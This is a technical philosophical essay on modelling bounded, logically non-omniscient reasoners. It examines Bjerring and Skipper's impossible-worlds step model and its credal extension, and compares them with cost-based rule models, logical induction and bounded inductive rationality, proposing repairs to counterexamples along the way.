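Suppose R contains modus ponens and exactly two worlds are accessible. The only truths at one are a and a → q, and the only truths at the other are b and b → q, where a, b and q are different atomic sentences. No sentence is true at both worlds, so the agent believes nothing. But each world has a 1-expansion that adds q. If we choose these two expansions, q is true at every accessible world, so ⟨1⟩Bq is true. The agent can therefore come to believe q in one step, although she has no beliefs to infer it from.

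This conflicts with a footnote in which Bjerring and Skipper say that if an agent believes p, and q follows from p only in more than n steps, then ⟨n⟩Bq is false. They presumably mean p to sum up everything she believes, since otherwise another belief might give her a shorter route to q. The claim fails even on that reading. If we add the sentence s ∧ (s → q) to both worlds, where s is another atomic sentence, it becomes her only belief. Deriving q from it takes three steps, two of conjunction elimination and one of modus ponens, but ⟨1⟩Bq is still true.

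The agent can't reach q by reasoning by cases, because she doesn't believe a ∨ b, even though q is easy to infer whichever of the two worlds is actual. And if there were a thousand accessible worlds, each with its own pair of premises, the model would count a thousand different inferences as one step. A natural repair is to let the agent reason only from sentences that are true at all accessible worlds, and to add the same conclusions to every accessible impossible world. n-distribution would still hold, because if the agent believes the premises, they are true at every accessible world.

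The other result is that two one-step moves in a row can reach a sentence that a single two-step move cannot. Let R contain only conjunction introduction, and let {a, b, c, d} be the set of truths at the only accessible world. Each sentence that a 1-expansion adds must be derivable within one step, but the definition doesn't limit how many such sentences it adds, so one 1-expansion adds both a ∧ b and c ∧ d. A second one-step move then reaches (a ∧ b) ∧ (c ∧ d), so ⟨1⟩⟨1⟩B((a ∧ b) ∧ (c ∧ d)) is true. But deriving that conjunction from a, b, c and d takes three rule applications, so ⟨2⟩B((a ∧ b) ∧ (c ∧ d)) is false.

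Two moves of one step can therefore take the agent further than one move of two steps. The difference grows quickly. Ten one-step moves can join 1,024 sentences into one conjunction, although doing so takes 1,023 rule applications. An agent with 100 beliefs could form all 10,000 of the conjunctions mentioned above in what the model counts as one step.

We can repair this by requiring that everything a move adds come from a single derivation with at most n rule applications. The first move could then add a ∧ b or c ∧ d but not both, and the agent would need three one-step moves to reach the long conjunction. Bjerring and Skipper's notation would allow this reading, since it relates one set of sentences to another, but they explain it as applying the limit to each added sentence separately. Theorem 1 would still hold, with the restrictions already noted, because its proof adds only the final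 conclusion. If we adopted both repairs, we could also drop the choice function, since every accessible impossible world would gain the same sentences.

### Giving each rule a cost

Anthia Solaki, Francesco Berto and Sonja Smets have developed similar dynamic models that represent effort in more detail. Their operator specifies a rule instead of a number of steps. As Soysal describes these models, the agent has a set of available rules and a limited cognitive capacity, and she can apply an available rule only if she has enough capacity left. Suppose that modus ponens takes 2 units of capacity, modus tollens takes 4, and she has 5. She can apply modus ponens twice or modus tollens once, but she can't apply both rules. Rasmussen's 2015 logic had also distinguished rules by effort.

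Solaki's dissertation, *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (2021), connects this approach to experimental evidence about the limits of human deduction. It also gives its basic logic of a single bounded agent a sound and complete axiom system, which the 2019 model lacks. It then models agents who combine their own deductions with information from sources of varying reliability, and distinguishes fast from slow thinking.

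Assigning a level of effort to each rule answers only some of the objections. It is clearly better than treating every rule application as equally easy. It also helps with the long conjunction, provided that each application adds only one conclusion, because the agent then has to spend effort on all three conclusions. But it does not settle which premises she may reason from, so the example with two accessible worlds needs a separate answer. It also does not answer Soysal's objection about prior belief, since these agents, too, come to believe an easy consequence only after they have applied the rule.

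Soysal grants that these models can do better on the problem of search, at least for single applications of rules. We could count a rule as available only if the agent would apply it within a short time when suitably prompted. This would add to the model the prompting question, which Bjerring and Skipper mention only informally. It does not solve the problem for longer derivations, where an agent may have all the rules she needs and enough capacity to apply them but still fail to find the right order.

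## What does the model offer for uncertainty about logic?

Someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd decimal digit of π might reasonably think it 10% likely to be a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to show that the probability axioms forbid her attitude. If A implies B, the axioms require at least as much confidence in B as in A. If the digit is a 7, this is provable in arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, she must be certain of that, so her credence (degree of confidence) that it is a 7 must be either 0 or 1.

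Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that logic or mathematics already settles. A person could remove it by calculating, without learning anything new about the world. A common argument for the probability axioms is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a bookmaker can offer such bets just by knowing a logical fact that the bettor doesn't, and ignorance of that sort need not be irrational.

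The 2019 model does not specify what her credence should be. She believes neither that the digit is a 7 nor that it isn't, and if the calculation takes more than n steps, she can't come to believe either within n steps. The model therefore treats the two claims alike, although she would be sensible to bet much more on the digit not being a 7.

### Adding credences to the model

In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (*Erkenntnis*, 2022), Skipper and Bjerring extend the model to credences. They reject two older proposals for much the same reasons they reject the two familiar views of impossible worlds. In 1983 Daniel Garber treated "A entails B" as an extra atomic sentence, so that an agent could be unsure of it. But his agents are still certain of every tautology, however complicated, in the language they use for a given problem. In 1967 Ian Hacking required credences to respect only the entailments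 an agent recognises, which allows her to recognise none.

In Bjerring and Skipper's model, each accessible world has a probability, and these add up to 1. The agent's credence in A is the total probability of the accessible worlds where A is true. Since impossible worlds obey no logic, her credences need not obey the probability axioms. When she reasons, an n-expansion of each accessible world replaces that world and takes over its probability.

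Suppose two worlds are accessible to an agent. The first has probability 0.7, and its only truth is "it is raining". The second has probability 0.3, and its only truths are "it is not raining" and "it is snowing". Her credence in rain is 0.7, but her credence in "it is raining or snowing" is 0, because neither world contains that sentence. If the rule set R contains disjunction introduction, which lets her infer an "or" sentence from either of its parts, she can add the sentence to the first world in one step, raising her credence in it to 0.7. If she adds it to both worlds, her credence is 1.

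The main result, n-preservation, replaces the demand that an agent's credence in a claim's consequences be at least as high as her credence in the claim. If B follows from A within n steps, and her credence in A is x, then after some n steps of reasoning her credence in B is at least x. Two further theorems show that she can become certain of anything provable using R within n steps and, if B follows from A within n steps, certain of B conditional on A.

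None of these theorems covers inferences from several premises, but the same method does. Suppose her credence is 0.9 that it is raining and 0.9 that the streets are wet if it is raining. The worlds where both are true have a total probability of at least 0.8. By applying modus ponens at each of them, she can reach a credence of at least 0.8 that the streets are wet, the lowest value the axioms allow.

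Impossible worlds create a problem for the usual definition of conditional credence, which divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B. An impossible world can contain A and B without containing their conjunction. Skipper and Bjerring instead divide the total probability of the worlds where A and B are both true by the total probability of the worlds where B is true. Bayes' theorem still holds on this definition.

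A few details in the paper's penultimate draft need correcting. It assumes finitely many impossible worlds, but its comprehension principle requires infinitely many. Assuming finitely many accessible worlds would be enough. The draft also overlooks cases where two worlds expand into the same one. Let R contain only double negation elimination, and let the accessible worlds be {¬¬p} and {¬¬p, p}, with probability 0.5 each. When the first gains p, it becomes the second, which should then have probability 1. The definition gives it 0.5, so we have to add the two probabilities. The draft also claims that if A and B are each within n steps of a world, A ∧ B is within n + 1. But from {¬¬a, ¬¬b}, a and b take one step each and a ∧ b takes three. The limit should be 2n + 1, as the way the 2019 theorem adds steps would suggest.

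### Credences that cannot fall

A more serious problem appears when the agent works out the digit of π. Suppose ten worlds are accessible, each with probability 0.1. Only "the digit is a 0" is true at the first, only "the digit is a 1" at the second, and so on. Her credence that the digit is a 7 is 0.1, as we wanted. Now suppose the digit is a 4, and the rules in R let her prove this within n steps, so she can become certain of it. Expansions never remove anything, so "the digit is a 7" is still true at a world with probability 0.1. So even once she is certain that the digit is a 4, she is still 10% confident that it is a 7.

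Reasoning can likewise raise, but never lower, her credence in any sentence that isn't itself about her credences. Yet finding out what a claim entails is often a reason to doubt the claim. Suppose she is 70% confident in a theory and 10% confident in a prediction, then discovers that the theory entails the prediction. The axioms require her to be at least as confident in the prediction as in the theory, and she could comply by becoming less confident in the theory. In the model, she can comply only by becoming more confident in the prediction.

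We could repair this by discarding worlds where her reasoning has uncovered a contradiction and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the π example, only the world with the correct answer would be left. n-preservation would then have to compare her credence in B with her credence in A after the reasoning, because the reasoning might have lowered her credence in A.

The repair would not settle what her initial credences should be. The model allows a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten digits, but it also allows 0.9 in a 7. If the accessible worlds contain nothing about the digit, it allows 0 in all ten. A credence of 0 can therefore mean either that she rejects a claim or that she has never considered it.

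The model also leaves open which inferences she should make. In the weather example, she could add "it is raining or snowing" to the snowy world alone, which would give her a credence of 0.3 in it, less than half her credence in rain. Berto and Jago objected that a theory of rationality should specify what agents ought to infer, not just what they can. Skipper and Bjerring reply that an agent who made every inference within reach would clutter her mind with trivialities, and that formal theories don't determine which evidence to gather either. They add that if we ought to do only what we can, the limit n at least rules out some demands. This is a fair reply about the choice of inferences, but it doesn't help with mistakes in the starting credences, such as being 90% sure of a 7 for no reason.

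### Credences as prices

Logical induction is mainly a theory of what credences to have in sentences before they are proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a share for each sentence, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence is the price at which she will buy or sell the share, and she sets new prices every day while a theorem prover slowly produces proofs. Traders are programs that use the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one a day and, once the sentence is proved, gain 50 cents on every purchase. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no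 such trader can exploit.

To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the traders and merge them into one, adding more each day. They limit each trader's losses and give less weight to those further down the list, so that the merged trader can exploit any market that one of its members can. Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because the amount a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with prices. If a trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

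In the limit, the prices form a coherent probability distribution, with $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence that the theorem prover can refute. Some guarantees also cover sentences that the prover has not yet reached. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run as its input grows, and no single proof covers all inputs. The price on day n of the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n still approaches $1 as n grows, even if running the program on that input would take far more than n days.

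For π, we need a sequence of digits so far out that nobody could calculate the nth one by day n. If no efficient method predicts them either, the price on day n of "the nth of these digits is a 7" approaches 10 cents, which matches the credence that seemed reasonable at the start.

But none of this determines the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. We could set every price on day 23 to zero and still have a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days never makes a market exploitable. We also can't calculate in general how long prices take to become good. Suppose we had a computable function that gave, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than $1, so for some margin it would still be too low after the given day. By searching for such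 a failure and for a proof at the same time, we could decide whether any sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do for arithmetic. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the lack of useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs as a gap in the theory.

Neither approach gives a firm answer to someone who has to name a credence in the 87,653rd digit now. Logical induction does explain what is wrong with being 90% sure of a 7 for one unpredictable digit after another: a very simple trader could exploit those credences. But it has no counterpart to n, because a day of trading is not a step in a proof, whereas Skipper and Bjerring's model can describe how a single inference changes an agent's credences.

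Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2026) defends using computable analysis to describe more realistic agents, and proves that no finitely additive probability measure is computable. Requiring credences to be computable is still a much weaker limit than a bound of n steps, since a computation can take any finite number of steps.

### Betting without the answer

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider choices rather than credences. In one of their examples, an agent can take 0.6 for certain or receive the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends only calculating the digit and choosing accordingly, which is probably not feasible. If the digit is as unpredictable as a coin toss, it seems clearly rational to take the 0.6.

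Their theory covers agents who face an endless series of choices and estimate their reward each time. For each choice, a hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward. A rational agent must meet two conditions. First, her estimates must not exceed her actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding her estimates, she must keep testing it by taking the options it recommends. She may go on rejecting it only if the total amount by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the promised ones grows without limit.

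Suppose she chooses in each round between a more distant digit and a known payment. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment never falls short of the promise, so she must eventually expect at least that much. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. The digits exceed this on average, so she must eventually expect about 0.5 or more. Since she may not overestimate, she has to earn the larger of the two amounts on average. In nearly all rounds, she must therefore choose the payment if it is above 0.5 and the digit if the payment is below 0.5.

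So she learns to take the 0.6, but she could choose the digit in the first million rounds and still be rational in this sense. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They argue that we could not in practice use any theory to work out the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

### Artificial reasoners and the choice of what to work out

In their 2019 paper, Bjerring and Skipper mention computers and robots as agents that can compute some, but not all, of the consequences of what is in their memory. Their other artificial examples are a classical proof generator and an agent that can apply modus ponens only once. They do not apply the model to an actual system.

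Bjerring and Skipper credit the idea of counting steps to step logic, which the computer scientists Jennifer Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed from 1986 onwards to describe reasoning that takes place in time. In step logic, a step is a tick of a clock, and at each tick the agent draws every conclusion that one rule application yields from its beliefs at the previous tick. The agent can also take account of the time. A single step can therefore add thousands of conclusions, which is normal in step logic but a problem for a model that is supposed to count rule applications. The 2019 model also has no clock, so its agents can't reason that a calculation is taking too long.

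A decision-maker needs to know when a calculation is worth doing. Suppose she can again take 0.6 or the value of a binary digit, and her credence that the digit is 1 is 0.5. This time she could calculate the digit before choosing. If she does, she has an even chance of finding a 1 and earning 1, and otherwise she takes the 0.6. Her expected reward is then 0.8, compared with 0.6 if she doesn't calculate, so the calculation is worth doing if it costs less than 0.2.

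To apply this rule, she needs a credence in each possible result and an estimate of the effort required. She can estimate the effort for digits of π from a known algorithm, but she doesn't know how long the shortest proof of Goldbach's conjecture is, or whether there is one. ⟨n⟩Bq may be true for some small n, but she may be unable to answer the logical question of whether it is. She also needs a rule for stopping. After a thousand steps without a proof, she has reason to continue only if the next steps are likely enough to succeed. The models that assign an amount of effort to each inference rule represent only the effort she uses, not what she can expect to gain.

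Logical induction doesn't fill this gap. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not select which questions to work on, and that there is no obvious way to make it concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture. They suggest that another program might use a logical inductor to find out which mathematical facts are related to the conjecture, but they call this speculative. The statistician Leonard Savage asked in 1967 for an extension of probability theory that takes the cost of thinking into account. In 2017, *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* still described a complete decision theory with computational costs as future work.
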